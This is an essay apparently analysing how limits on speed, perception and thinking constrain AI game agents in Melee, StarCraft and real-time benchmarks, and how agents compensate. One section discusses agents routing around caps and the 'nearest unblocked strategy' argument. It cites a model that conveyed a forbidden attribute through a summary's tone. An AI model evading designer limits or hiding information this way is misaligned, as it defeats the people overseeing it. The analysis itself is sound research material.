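Astra's thinking was not held to human limits. The foundation's run of Astra at its highest reasoning setting cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. Human participants received about $13 per attempted game, mostly for their time. The foundation estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra also kept notes in its own compact notation on where objects were and which steps should come next, while the human participants had no scratch pad.

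The comparison probably also overstates the machine's advantage slightly. Participants earned an extra $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to finish quickly but not to save actions. A person who can undo a mistake at once may prefer to try something and see what happens. People asked to use as few actions as possible might well do better than the baseline. Even so, the result is close to what the chess calculation predicts, which is that a machine can keep a large advantage in choosing actions even when it takes no more of them than a person does.

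### Agents that lose their edge when they slow down

The result was the opposite in Super Smash Bros. Melee. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained an agent through self-play. It read the game's state directly from memory and could act 30 times a second, with no added delay. At two major tournaments, it played professionals ranked between 16th and 70th. Against the ten opponents whose results the paper lists, it scored 65 knockouts and lost 36 lives.

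The agent's judgement doesn't seem to have been especially good. One player discovered that crouching at the edge of the stage made the agent stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side. It had also trained with only one character on one stage. It could still beat professionals despite these flaws, which suggests that much of its advantage lay in its reactions.

Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, then tested delays by queuing each action so that it took effect a fixed time after the agent chose it. They trained a separate agent for each delay. Against the game's hardest built-in opponent, delays of up to 250 ms slowed learning and greatly reduced the final rewards. They also tried delays of up to 333 ms in six games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Longer delays led to significantly lower scores in five of them, with slightly mixed results in the sixth,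 Ms. Pacman.

Finally, they arranged matches against a player called Professor Pro, the best in Britain and 41st in the world.

| Delay | Agent predicts the game's state when its action will take effect | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 frames (200 ms) | No | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 frames (200 ms) | Yes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 frames (233 ms) | Yes | 10 | 2 | 5 |

None of the delayed agents won more games than it lost against a player in the middle of the range that the 2017 agent had beaten. They had this result even though they kept other physical advantages, including the ability to act 30 times a second, several times as often as top StarCraft professionals. The comparison with the 2017 agent isn't exact, because the opponents, training methods and training times all differed. But the controlled tests support the same conclusion, and together they make a strong case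 that most of the original agent's advantage in Melee was motor.

A delay does more than slow an agent's hands, however. It also gives the agent a harder problem to solve, because the agent has to choose an action without knowing what the situation will be when the action takes effect. In Melee, each character can be in any of more than 300 states, such as jumping, rolling or recovering from a blow, and the right action depends on which. The agent must also take into account the actions already in its queue. With 54 possible actions and six of them waiting, the queue alone can take

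$$54^6 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{10}$$

different forms. People face the same problem, but their brains constantly predict the near future, which is how they can catch a ball despite their slow reactions. The agent with no ability to predict lost every game at 200 ms, while one with that ability won three out of eight after less than half as much training. Those are very few games, but the agents that predicted far enough ahead to cancel the delay also did much better in matches between agents.

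The fall in performance under a delay overstates how much of an agent's advantage came from speed alone, since part of the fall occurs because the agent never learned a skill that people have. This probably explains much of the fall in the Atari results, because the researchers gave those agents no separate model for predicting the game.

### What makes a game depend on speed

The difference between Melee and chess depends largely on how long a player has to answer an opponent's move. Suppose an opponent begins one of $k$ equally likely attacks, each of which needs a different defence. The attack lands after a time $w$, and the agent takes a time $d$ to react. The agent's chance of choosing the right defence is then

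$$P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le w \\ 1/k & \text{if } d > w \end{cases}$$

An agent that reacts in 33 ms can block all three of an opponent's possible attacks if each takes 150 ms to land. If a cap slows the agent to 250 ms, it has to guess and blocks only a third of them. More computation can't help if the opponent chooses at random, because the agent must commit before it can see which attack is coming. Real opponents have habits, so a good predictor should do somewhat better than a third. In chess, by contrast, $w$ is effectively as long as the player's clock allows, and anyone can move the pieces fast enough.

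This also explains why GT Sophy could tolerate a delay that was so damaging in Melee. The next corner of a race track is always in the same place, so $k$ is 1 and the agent can begin its response as early as necessary. Other drivers can choose what to do, so the result for an empty track may not carry over to a crowded one.

Under the formula, a small change in a cap can also have a large effect or none at all. If every attack takes at least 150 ms to land, slowing an agent from 33 to 100 ms does not weaken its defence, but slowing it from 140 to 160 ms removes most of it. Similarly, in Capture the Flag, the agents' win rate against the scripted bots held steady until their average time to a successful tag passed 375 ms, then began to fall.

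Most of the larger games require both fast and slow decisions. A Dota 2 player may have a fraction of a second to interrupt a spell and several minutes to profit from a lead in gold. In StarCraft, choosing which army to build is a slow decision, but AlphaStar's bursts of commands in combat probably decided its matches of December 2018. How much advantage remains under a cap depends on whether the quick exchanges can decide the match by themselves or only give one side a slight edge.

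Before training an agent, a designer can roughly estimate how much advantage it will keep under a cap at human speed by listing the game events that require a quick response and measuring how long each allows. The agent will lose its reliable response to events that allow enough time for a machine but not for a person. If a game has many such events and missing one is a serious setback, as in a fighting game, the cap will remove much of the agent's advantage. If it has few or none, the agent will play almost as well as before.

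## How optimised agents make up for a limit on one channel

A list of the quick events in a game gives only a first estimate of how much a cap will reduce an agent's performance, because an agent that trains under the cap can change how it plays. If it can't react in time to block an attack, it can learn to predict the attack or to strike first. If it has fewer commands, it can learn to choose them better. This is cross-channel substitution, in which an optimised agent uses an uncapped channel to recover performance lost to a cap on another.

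The agent doesn't need any wish to escape the limit. Training strengthens whatever leads to wins, and when a cap rules out winning by speed, training strengthens other ways of winning. (AlphaStar's habit of saving commands for combat was a different way round a cap, because the agent still gained its advantage by acting fast.)

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose an agent's performance $P$ depends only on its motor capacity $m$ and its cognitive capacity $c$. A designer caps $m$ at $\bar m$, while hardware and training time limit $c$ to $\bar c$. Training then searches for the best performance available within those limits:

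$$P^*(\bar m) = \max_{m,\,c} P(m,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m \le \bar m, \;\; c \le \bar c$$

The shadow price of the cap is the rate at which this best performance would rise if the designer loosened the cap slightly:

$$\lambda = \frac{dP^*}{d\bar m}$$

If the agent has no use for more speed, the shadow price is zero and the cap doesn't reduce its performance. When the shadow price is high, even a small loophole in the cap would improve performance a lot, so training is more likely to find one.

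How well thinking can replace speed depends on the task. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another, such as machines for workers, by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. With equal weights on the two capacities, their standard formula is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}m^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}c^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

When $\sigma = 1$, this becomes $P = \sqrt{mc}$. When $\sigma$ falls to 0, the two capacities are perfect complements, and performance equals whichever is smaller.

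The numbers below are made up for illustration. A person has 1 unit of each capacity and performs at 1. An uncapped agent has 10 units of each and performs at 10. The designer then holds $m$ at the human value of 1 and leaves $c$ uncapped.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Performance with $c = 10$ | Performance with $c = 100$ | Shadow price with $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
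| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 1.0 |

The same cap reduces the agent to human level in one task but leaves it more than four times as good as a person in another. A fighting game is close to the first task when opponents attack at random and too fast for anyone to respond.

The difference grows as agents improve. With an elasticity below 1, the cap puts a ceiling on performance however well the agent thinks. At 0.5, performance approaches but never reaches 2. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, so a cap that looks adequate today will constrain agents less as their thinking improves.

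A designer can't tell from the shadow price which of these cases applies, because it is about 1 both for perfect complements, where the cap works completely, and for an elasticity of 2, where it works worst. To judge a cap, the designer also needs to know how much it would help to improve thinking while the cap stays in place.

The formula simplifies real tasks. Motor and cognitive capacity have no natural units, and the elasticity may change as a cap tightens. For example, an agent might easily make up for a 100 ms delay by predicting ahead, but be unable to make up for a delay of one second.

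### Impaired agents and retrained agents

Researchers can limit an agent's actions after training or train it under the limit from the start, and the results may differ a great deal. An agent limited after training keeps habits that suited its old abilities. If it learned to wait for each attack and block it on sight, it will go on waiting after an added delay has made blocking impossible.

A retrained agent can drop that habit. It could also keep its old policy if nothing better existed, so with ideal training it would do at least as well as the impaired agent. Let $J(\pi)$ be the performance of policy $\pi$ under the cap, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy the agent learned without it. Then

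$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_0)$$

To see how large the difference might be in the illustration, suppose training can provide 20 units of capacity in total, and the uncapped agent divides them equally between speed and thinking. An impaired agent has $m = 1$ and $c = 10$, because the cap leaves nine units of speed unused. A retrained agent can move those nine units into thinking, which gives it $c = 19$.

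| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Impaired agent | Retrained agent | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 18% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 50% |

The last column is the most direct measure of substitution:

$$\frac{P_{\text{retrained}} - P_{\text{impaired}}}{P_{\text{uncapped}} - P_{\text{impaired}}}$$

To calculate how much an agent makes up for a cap, a researcher has to test it without the cap, with the cap but no further training, and again after training under the cap. The Capture the Flag researchers ran only the first two tests, making the aim of already trained agents less accurate for the second. Their results probably understate how well an agent could play with human aim if it were trained that way.

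In practice, however, a cap may make the problem so much harder to learn that the agent never finds the better policy that exists.

### Predicting the present in Melee

That is roughly what happened when researchers first slowed down agents for Super Smash Bros. Melee. The agent that beat professionals in 2017 reacted in two frames, or 33 ms. Firoiu and colleagues acknowledged that this was the main criticism of it, but noted that it played Captain Falcon, perhaps the popular character least able to exploit such fast reactions. His attacks take around 15 frames to become active, while some characters can hit an opponent on the next frame.

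They also trained agents with a delay. To help an agent cope with a $k$-frame delay, they showed it the last $k + 1$ frames and the actions it had taken on them. Agents with delays of two or four frames became fairly strong, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames. They suspected that the delay hurt training as well as play, because it separates each action further from its reward and so makes it harder to learn which action earned the reward.

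They addressed the problem more systematically in 2018. They delayed the agent's actions with a queue that held $d$ actions. At each step the agent added its latest choice to the back, and the game carried out the action at the front.

The agents that played against people acted on every second frame. If an agent acts on every $f$th frame, its average reaction time is

$$df + \frac{f-1}{2} \text{ frames}$$

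because an event may happen during a frame that the agent skips. With six actions in the queue, this comes to 12.5 frames, or about 208 ms. With seven it is 14.5 frames, or about 242 ms. Firoiu and colleagues took 12 frames as the shortest delay plausible for a human and 15 as the average.

The agent could see the queue, so in principle it lacked no information about its own situation, but it had many more situations to tell apart. If the game has $|S|$ possible states and the agent has $|A|$ possible actions, the number of situations grows from

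$$|S| \quad \text{to} \quad |S| \times |A|^d$$

With the Melee agent's 54 actions, each extra step of delay multiplies the number by 54.

A neural network doesn't have to be trained on every situation, because it can generalise from similar ones. But the enlarged problem still contains a lot of unnecessary detail. The queued actions matter only because they will change the state of the game before the agent's next choice takes effect. An agent that could predict the state at that point could ignore the queue and treat the problem as if there were no delay.

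Firoiu and colleagues gave the agent a learned model to do this. The model, $M$, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Starting from the current state $s_t$, the agent applies it to each queued action in turn:

$$s_{t,0} = s_t, \qquad s_{t,i+1} = M(s_{t,i},\, a_{t-d+i})$$

Suppose the queue contains a jump, a drift to the left and an attack. The model first predicts where the character will be after starting the jump. It then applies the drift to that predicted state, and the attack to the result. After $d$ rounds, the agent has an estimate of the game state when its new action will take effect, and it chooses that action as if the estimate were the current state.

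The model combines two kinds of prediction. One network adjusts the previous state, which works well for quantities that change smoothly, such as position and speed. Another builds a new state from scratch, which suits abrupt changes, as when a running character is stunned. A third network sets the balance between them for each part of the state. The researchers trained all three by comparing their predictions with what happened next in the game.

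They also credited each action only with rewards that came after it left the queue, because it couldn't affect anything before then. During training, they gave the true later state of the game to the network that evaluated the agent's progress, because only the agent playing the game needed to predict that state.

One experiment tested the value of prediction by training three agents with the same delay of four steps. One agent didn't predict at all, one predicted two steps ahead and one predicted all four. When the agents trained against one another, the one that predicted all four steps beat the other two by a wide margin.

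This is the clearest evidence of substitution in Melee. All three agents had the same delay, so the winner's advantage came from what it computed, not from acting sooner. But without an undelayed agent for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the performance lost to the delay was recovered by prediction.

The predictive agent did slightly worse than the others against the game's built-in opponent, which is easy to exploit, because the extra computation for prediction slowed its training.

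The matches against Professor Pro also suggest that prediction helps, but they are much weaker evidence. At a delay of 12 frames, the agent without prediction lost all six of its games and the predictive agent won three of its eight. If the two had been equally strong, all three wins would still have gone to the predictive agent about 15% of the time.

This form of substitution came from human design as well as training. People noticed that human brains anticipate the near future, built a similar ability into the agent and then trained it. A designer who relies on a delay to keep an agent at a level humans can match therefore has to consider what other people might add to the agent, as well as what it could learn by itself.

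Computing time and the opponent's choices limited how far prediction could go. On 2018 hardware, an agent that looked nine steps ahead couldn't keep up with the game. A cap on computation would also have restricted how much prediction could compensate for other limits. The model treated the opponent as part of the environment, so it could learn what opponents usually did but couldn't predict what a particular one was about to choose. A person who plays unpredictably can exploit that.

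### Fighting-game agents since then

Agents with human-like delays have done well against professionals in at least one other fighting game. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents for Blade & Soul with an average delay of 230 ms, the average reaction time of the game's professional players. The agents and the professionals used the same type of character with the same skills.

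The developers trained agents in three styles of play. Against professionals, the aggressive agent won 11 games and lost 1, the balanced agent won 5 and lost 7, and the defensive agent won 5 and lost 5. All three reacted equally slowly, so the differences came from how they played or from luck in a small number of games. Attacking may make up for slow reactions, because the attacker chooses when an exchange begins and the other player has to react. This is only an inference, because the evaluation didn't include the same agents without a delay.

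*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) describes a simpler test using Footsies, a fighting game with only movement, blocking and a few attacks. With no delay, agents reacted perfectly and play became purely reactive. As the delay grew, agents could respond to fewer attacks and had to predict what their opponent intended. At very long delays, play became almost random.

Here training produced the shift from reacting to predicting, without anyone adding a special model. But prediction can make up for a delay only until the point at which play becomes random. An agent has to predict the future from the present, and after a long enough delay it can predict very little. In terms of the illustration, the elasticity was higher for short delays than for long ones.

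Melee agents have also changed a great deal since 2018. Firoiu started a successor to the original agent. Writing as vladfi1 in *Slippi-AI*, he explains that it first imitates recorded human games, which makes it play much more like a person. It then improves through self-play. *Project nabla* (2022) combined the same two kinds of training with a delay of only two frames.

*Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, October 2026) presents two networks that learned from about 840,000 human games and then by reinforcement. Each can play all 26 characters. The smaller one won 240 of 244 games against fourteen other agents, but those agents had delays of 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 ms), and Faynt had none.

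Janati and colleagues say that they haven't isolated the effect of that difference. But Faynt won all 68 games they ran against a version of Slippi-AI without a delay, so it didn't need faster reactions to beat at least one capable opponent. The results don't show how many of the 240 wins Faynt would have kept with a delay of its own. Since its opponents in these tests were machines, they also don't show how a delayed agent would now do against the best people.

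They left out the delay because they wanted the strongest possible agent and expected a delay to make it less responsive. If prediction could make up for a delay completely, they would have had less reason to avoid one.

Some agents gain little from extra speed. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) let Street Fighter II agents choose both an action and how long to hold it. The agents could act very often and react almost instantly, but in most cases they did best when they consistently held their actions for a long time. Relaxing a moderate cap on how often such an agent acts would barely improve its performance.

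### AlphaStar with more and fewer actions

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained versions of their StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, with action limits from zero to twice the normal one, and one version with no limit. The normal limit was 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. They rated each version by Elo against a fixed set of test agents, on a scale where a program that never acts is rated 0.

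The last column below estimates the shadow price as the change in rating from one row to the next, divided by the number of extra actions allowed.

| Limit compared with normal | Actions per five seconds | Elo rating | Elo gained per extra action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 520 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 83 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 21 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 0.4 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | −6 |
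| No limit | Unlimited | 1,392 | |

An agent needs very few actions to play reasonably well. The version with a tenth of the normal limit could issue only about 26 commands a minute, but its Elo rating was 542 points above that of the game's built-in Elite bot, which gives it an expected score of about 96% against the bot. Its expected score against the version with the normal limit was only about 9%, so the very tight cap still made it much weaker.

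AlphaStar's rating hardly changed between half the normal action limit and the full limit. The agent may have substituted thinking for speed, learning to choose its commands better when it had only half as many, or it may never have needed the other half. To tell these explanations apart, DeepMind would have had to take the agent trained with the normal limit and test it with half as many actions, without retraining.

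Surprisingly, the agent with no limit rated 148 points below the one with the normal limit, so it would be expected to take only about 30% of the points when the two play each other. An ideal learner would do no worse with more actions available, because it could leave them unused, so the training process must have made poor use of the extra actions.

Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the agent may have focused more on refining its control of units than on learning varied strategies. Speed would then be substituting for strategy, rather than the other way round. For a very fast agent, each improvement in control helps immediately, while a new strategy may lose at first and win only after long practice. This account fits TLO's impression that the agents became more varied once DeepMind restricted their actions.

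This explanation is a guess, though, and the ratings don't measure variety. The gap might instead come from luck in training, because two agents trained identically can turn out differently, or from other training settings that happened to suit the normal limit best. Luck in individual games can't explain it, because DeepMind estimated each rating from 11,000 games.

The experiment also used a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. The agents played on one map, always as Protoss against Protoss, and trained for at most ten billion steps. They played half their games against themselves and half against past versions, more often against the versions they found hard to beat. The league left out the special agents that DeepMind normally used to expose weaknesses. Adding those agents at the normal limit raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824. They might also have exploited an agent that relied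 on fast control and a narrow strategy, in which case the disadvantage of a loose limit could shrink or disappear under full training.

Despite these doubts, the result suggests that a limit on actions may, over some range, make an agent stronger by steering its training towards better decisions. That is useful for studying strategy, but less welcome to anyone who hoped a slower agent would also be less capable.

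### Measured tasks and forbidden plans

In a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled how an employee divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only part of the work. One of their examples is a teacher, who can prepare pupils for standardised tests or encourage their curiosity. If the school pays for test scores, the teacher has a reason to neglect curiosity, so the school may do better to pay a flat salary.

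Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. In their model, the best rate of pay for results on that task is

$$\beta = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r v\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The denominator reduces the rate when the employee dislikes risk (a high $r$) and the measurement is noisy (a high variance $v$). $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly extra effort on each task becomes harder as the employee does more of it.

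The most important term here is $C_{12}$, which describes how much effort on one task adds to the difficulty of the other. When it is large, paying for the measured task draws effort away from the other task, so the numerator of the formula lowers the best rate of pay. The best rate can even be negative, which means the employer would charge the employee for doing more of the measured task.

A cap on an agent's speed resembles such a charge. In a well-behaved problem, charging the agent the shadow price for each unit of speed would lead it to choose the same speed as the cap does. If speed and thinking compete for the same training time or space in a neural network, the charge frees some of that time or space for thinking. This is the shift from $c = 10$ to $c = 19$ in the illustration. If they don't compete, a cap on one frees nothing for the other.

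The comparison with employees is inexact. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer worries that the unmeasured task will get too little effort, while someone concerned about control may worry that an agent will put too much into planning. An employee's energy is also fixed, but a developer can buy more computing power. A developer who responds to a speed cap by spending more on training may therefore improve the agent's thinking even if the cap itself frees no resources.

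Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, gave the name "nearest unblocked strategy" to a related argument in AI safety. If designers forbid an AI's preferred plan because it is harmful, the AI will turn to the best plan that the rule doesn't cover, which may be nearly the same. For example, an AI told to make people happy might plan to give them heroin. If the designers banned heroin, it could still consider other drugs.

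The argument depends on the AI having many good plans to choose from. If it has 1,000 plans with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, forbidding the best ten lowers the highest available score by only about 0.01. For example, in the MONA loan experiment, a model that had to leave an applicant's nationality out of its summary learned to convey it through the summary's tone.

A numerical cap is harder to get around than a list of forbidden plans, because it excludes every plan that needs more speed than the cap allows, including plans nobody has thought of. How much the cap weakens an agent depends on how good the best plan within the cap is. AlphaStar still played almost as well as usual when DeepMind halved its action limit, but not when DeepMind cut the limit to a tenth.

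## Whether the three channels can be limited separately

When DeepMind halved AlphaStar's action limit, it also restricted the agent's perception, because each camera movement counted as an action. If limits on perception, action and thinking affect one another in this way, a designer can't set them independently, and a researcher may attribute a result to the wrong limit.

### Looking uses up actions

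Human players face the same trade-off. *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool in the Study of Complex Skill Learning* (Thompson, Blair and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from 3,360 StarCraft II players and found that players spent about 87% of game time in cycles of moving the screen to a place and then acting there.

Players also look around just to stay informed. In a video from November 2026, T1's Faker checks other parts of the League of Legends map and the scoreboard more than 20 times in seven seconds, while his character is only walking. 飯田 (2026) explains in *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* that he does this by pressing keys. Under AlphaStar's limit of 22 actions in five seconds, those checks would use about two thirds of the actions allowed in that time.

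Suppose a map has twelve places, six of them need help, and each of those six needs four commands. An agent that sees the whole map and has 24 actions can help all six. An agent with a camera must spend an action to look at each place, and half the places it checks need nothing. Each place it helps therefore costs two looks and four commands:

$$\frac{24}{2 + 4} = 4 \text{ places}$$

The agent spends 8 of its 24 actions on looking and 16 on commands. The camera therefore reduces its commands as much as a cut from 24 actions to 16 would for an agent with a full view. If the designer raises the limit to 48, the agent can also see more, because it can check all twelve places, give all 24 commands and still have 12 actions left.

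A designer could limit looks and commands separately, say to 8 looks and 16 commands, so that the agent can't give up commands to get extra looks. But people do trade one for the other. When a fight starts, the League of Legends player Faker can stop checking the map and use the same hand for his character's abilities. It would be more realistic to put looks and commands under a single time limit, with each taking as long as it takes a person.

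Even then, the agent might learn far more than a human from each look, because it could read every detail each time. 飯田 reports that Faker is thought to notice what has changed since he last saw a place, without taking in the whole screen, and that he sometimes switches views out of habit.

### What an agent computes during a delay

Human reaction time includes seeing, deciding and moving, which the Model Human Processor treats as separate steps. An artificial delay copies only the total time, so an agent can go on computing while it waits. A program that examines a million chess positions a second would examine 240,000 during a delay of 240 ms.

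People can use only part of the time during a delay. A player can look at the next target while a finger is still finishing the last command. But when two signals arrive close together and need different responses, people usually respond late to the second, because they mostly choose one response at a time. This effect is called the psychological refractory period. A delayed agent doesn't have this bottleneck unless its designers add one. The Melee agents, for example, kept choosing new actions while up to seven earlier ones waited in the queue, and the best of them used predictive models to make those choices.

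*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes voice assistants designed to reason while the user is still speaking. It reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, a small, fast model had enough time to finish its reasoning before the user stopped speaking in 88% of cases, and a slower model in 52%. Someone who timed only the pause before the answer would miss all of that reasoning.

The human measurement that a designer would copy is also hard to divide into the three channels. Thompson, Blair and colleagues measured how long players took to act after moving the screen to a new place. This delay includes recognising what is there, deciding what to do and moving the hand. Of the 15 measures they compared, it best distinguished silver-league players from platinum-league players, who are two levels higher. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* (Thompson, O'Camb and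 colleagues, 2023) calls the delay "looking-doing latency" and bases its main measure of skill on it. A designer who uses a professional's latency as an agent's motor limit is therefore copying a figure that reflects skill as well as hand speed.

Slowing the game down for people wouldn't separate the channels either. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *link did alphastar just click faster* suggests running StarCraft at a tenth of its normal speed, as an equivalent of slow chess. Players would then have more time both to think and to click, so any improvement could come from either one.

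### When thinking makes an agent late

Agents built on large language models have the opposite problem from AlphaStar, because they are usually much slower than people. A language model reasons by generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it normally acts only when it has finished, so the time it spends thinking is part of its reaction time.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten games, mostly well-known titles from the 1990s, using only the image on the screen. The models took so long to respond that the game had often changed by the time they acted. The two best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the games on average. In VideoGameBench Lite, a second version, the game pauses while the model thinks, and the best score was 1.6%.

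The score tripled in the Lite version, which pauses the game, entirely because that version averages over three games instead of ten. Gemini and Claude reached only one checkpoint in either version, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*. Pausing did help GPT-4o, which reached that checkpoint only in the Lite version, and Zhang and colleagues report that every model got further with pausing when progress was measured on a finer scale. Slowness was clearly not the models' only difficulty, though. In a separate practice game, Gemini couldn't drag a marker along any of ten paths, while one of the researchers managed all ten with the same controls.

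By late 2026, models had much more to gain from a pause. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested them on 50 short games and web tasks. Claude Opus 5, set to reason at length, completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped during its reasoning and 14% when it didn't. The best result for any of the twelve models with the clock running was 44%. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. (On the web tasks GPT-6 Astra beat people by 52.2% to 7.3%, perhaps because it could absorb long instructions faster.)

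*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused while it responded. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. In one version of Snake, the snake moves every 667 ms, so it would take 28 steps before a 19-second response arrived.

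League of Legends, the game in Elon Musk's challenge, is also still very hard for general-purpose models. Yu (2026), in *LOLPlay*, set them 36 small tasks in a live game, with beginner-level computer opponents or none. GPT-6 Astra completed 25% of the tasks at low reasoning effort, taking 7.5 seconds per response, and 16.7% at high effort, taking 16.7 seconds. No model passed any of the checks that required killing an enemy champion. During one battle, Astra took 144 seconds to choose where to click. By then its character had died, and an inactivity warning covered the spot it had chosen. Two experienced players completed all 36 tasks between them.

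A minimum reaction time of 250 ms does not restrict an agent that takes 7.5 seconds to respond. A cap on clicks might occasionally matter, because one response can contain several. Pausing the game favors the agent by giving it unlimited time for decisions that a person has to make while the game runs.

A compromise is to let the agent think for as long as it likes and then move the game forward to match. *OmniGameArena* (2026) does this using the model's measured thinking time, which leaves players about 18 actions per game instead of about 42. Tang and colleagues also tried charging for tokens. If a model generates $n$ tokens before acting, the game advances by

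$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{64} \text{ seconds}$$

In a board game with ten seconds for each move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 1,501 tokens on its first move, mostly rechecking coordinates. This took 12.5 seconds, so it ran out of time. At 64 tokens a second it would have needed 23.5 seconds, and on hardware twice as fast as Google's, just over six. A limit on reaction time therefore also limits a language model's thinking, and it loosens whenever the hardware gets faster. Counting tokens instead of seconds removes this dependence on hardware speed, although a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model.

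Some agents avoid the problem by thinking at other times. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds of this, Jev's score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from the slower model during play. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) has an agent carry out a queue of planned actions while the model works on the next plan. Its best version raised average progress only from 25.0% to 26.5%. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) instead trains a small model to judge when to stop reasoning and act, which makes it more robust as time pressure increases.

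### Inputs that do some of the thinking

An agent's input can also contain the results of work that a person would have to do. Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five a "distance to me" figure for each unit in the game. A human player judging whether an enemy is within range has to find and recognise both characters on the screen, estimate the distance between them and compare it with a remembered range. OpenAI Five could skip most of these steps.

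Replacing an agent's list of objects with a screen image limits what it perceives and also gives it more to work out, such as how far away things are. This is true whether judging distance counts as perception or thinking, which is debatable. If the agent then plays worse, it may have missed something important or had less capacity left for strategy.

The recent tests of language models handle this differently. Tang and colleagues labelled each clickable item with its function, to test timing rather than the ability to find buttons. Pan and colleagues supplied a list of legal moves and text descriptions that could include calculated distances and timings.

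A Gemini model finished *Pokémon Blue* in a public demonstration, but it had special tools for navigation and memory, and its developer sometimes gave it direct instructions. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what it could see or plan unaided. Zhang and colleagues banned all such help, which they say explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no checkpoint in the very similar *Pokémon Crystal*.

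Without such help, someone who sees only the score can mistake a failure of perception for not knowing how to play. Yu describes a League of Legends game in which DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash responded quickly but kept clicking on the wrong parts of the shop. It used all 100 of its permitted responses without getting past the first level.

### Testing the limits together

A defender of separate limits could accept all this and still argue that they are useful if designers state all three together and test them by varying one at a time. Stating them together is enough for someone who only wants an agent that people can beat, because they can test it under all three limits without knowing which one made it beatable. Someone who wants to measure judgement needs to know how each limit affects the result, and varying one at a time can mislead them about that.

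The map with six places in need of help shows how. The table gives the number of places each agent can help.

| | 48 actions | 24 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole map visible | 6 | 6 |
| Camera | 6 | 4 |

Adding either limit alone to an unrestricted agent has no effect, but adding both cuts the result by a third. If a researcher instead starts with both limits, removing either one restores the full result, so each limit appears to be responsible for the whole loss.

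A factorial experiment avoids this by testing every combination. If each of the three channels is either limited or unlimited, there are $2^3 = 8$ combinations. In StarCraft, the researcher might limit perception with a strict camera, action to human rates and accuracy, and thinking with a much smaller neural network. The input format, any delay, and the rule on whether camera movements count as actions would have to stay the same throughout.

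The researcher can then calculate how far two limits interact. Let $y_{pm}$ be the agent's performance, where $p$ and $m$ are 1 if perception and action are limited and 0 if they aren't. The interaction is

$$(y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00})$$

This difference is zero if the perceptual limit has the same effect whether or not action is limited. In the table it is $(4 - 6) - (6 - 6) = -2$. With results from all eight combinations, the researcher can make the same comparison both when thinking is limited and when it is not.

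Such an experiment would take a lot of computing power, because the researcher would have to train a new agent for each combination, and preferably several in case one run was unusually lucky. AlphaStar's full training involved twelve agents, each using 32 specialised chips for 44 days. Repeating it for all eight combinations at the same time would take 3,072 chips.

The interaction would also be hard to detect in games against human opponents. If each of four ratings came from 100 evenly matched games, the standard error of the interaction would be about 70 Elo points, so only an interaction larger than roughly 140 points could be distinguished from chance.

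Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests every combination of limits on perception, action and thinking. Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's camera limit on agents trained only to imitate people, and its action limit on agents also trained by reinforcement learning, so their results can't show how the two limits interact.

Tang and colleagues come closest. They crossed three ways of running the clock with two levels of reasoning effort, for six models. These are Claude Opus 5's success rates under two of the clocks:

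| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Game paused during reasoning | 62% | 70% |
| Game advances with each token | 44% | 30% |

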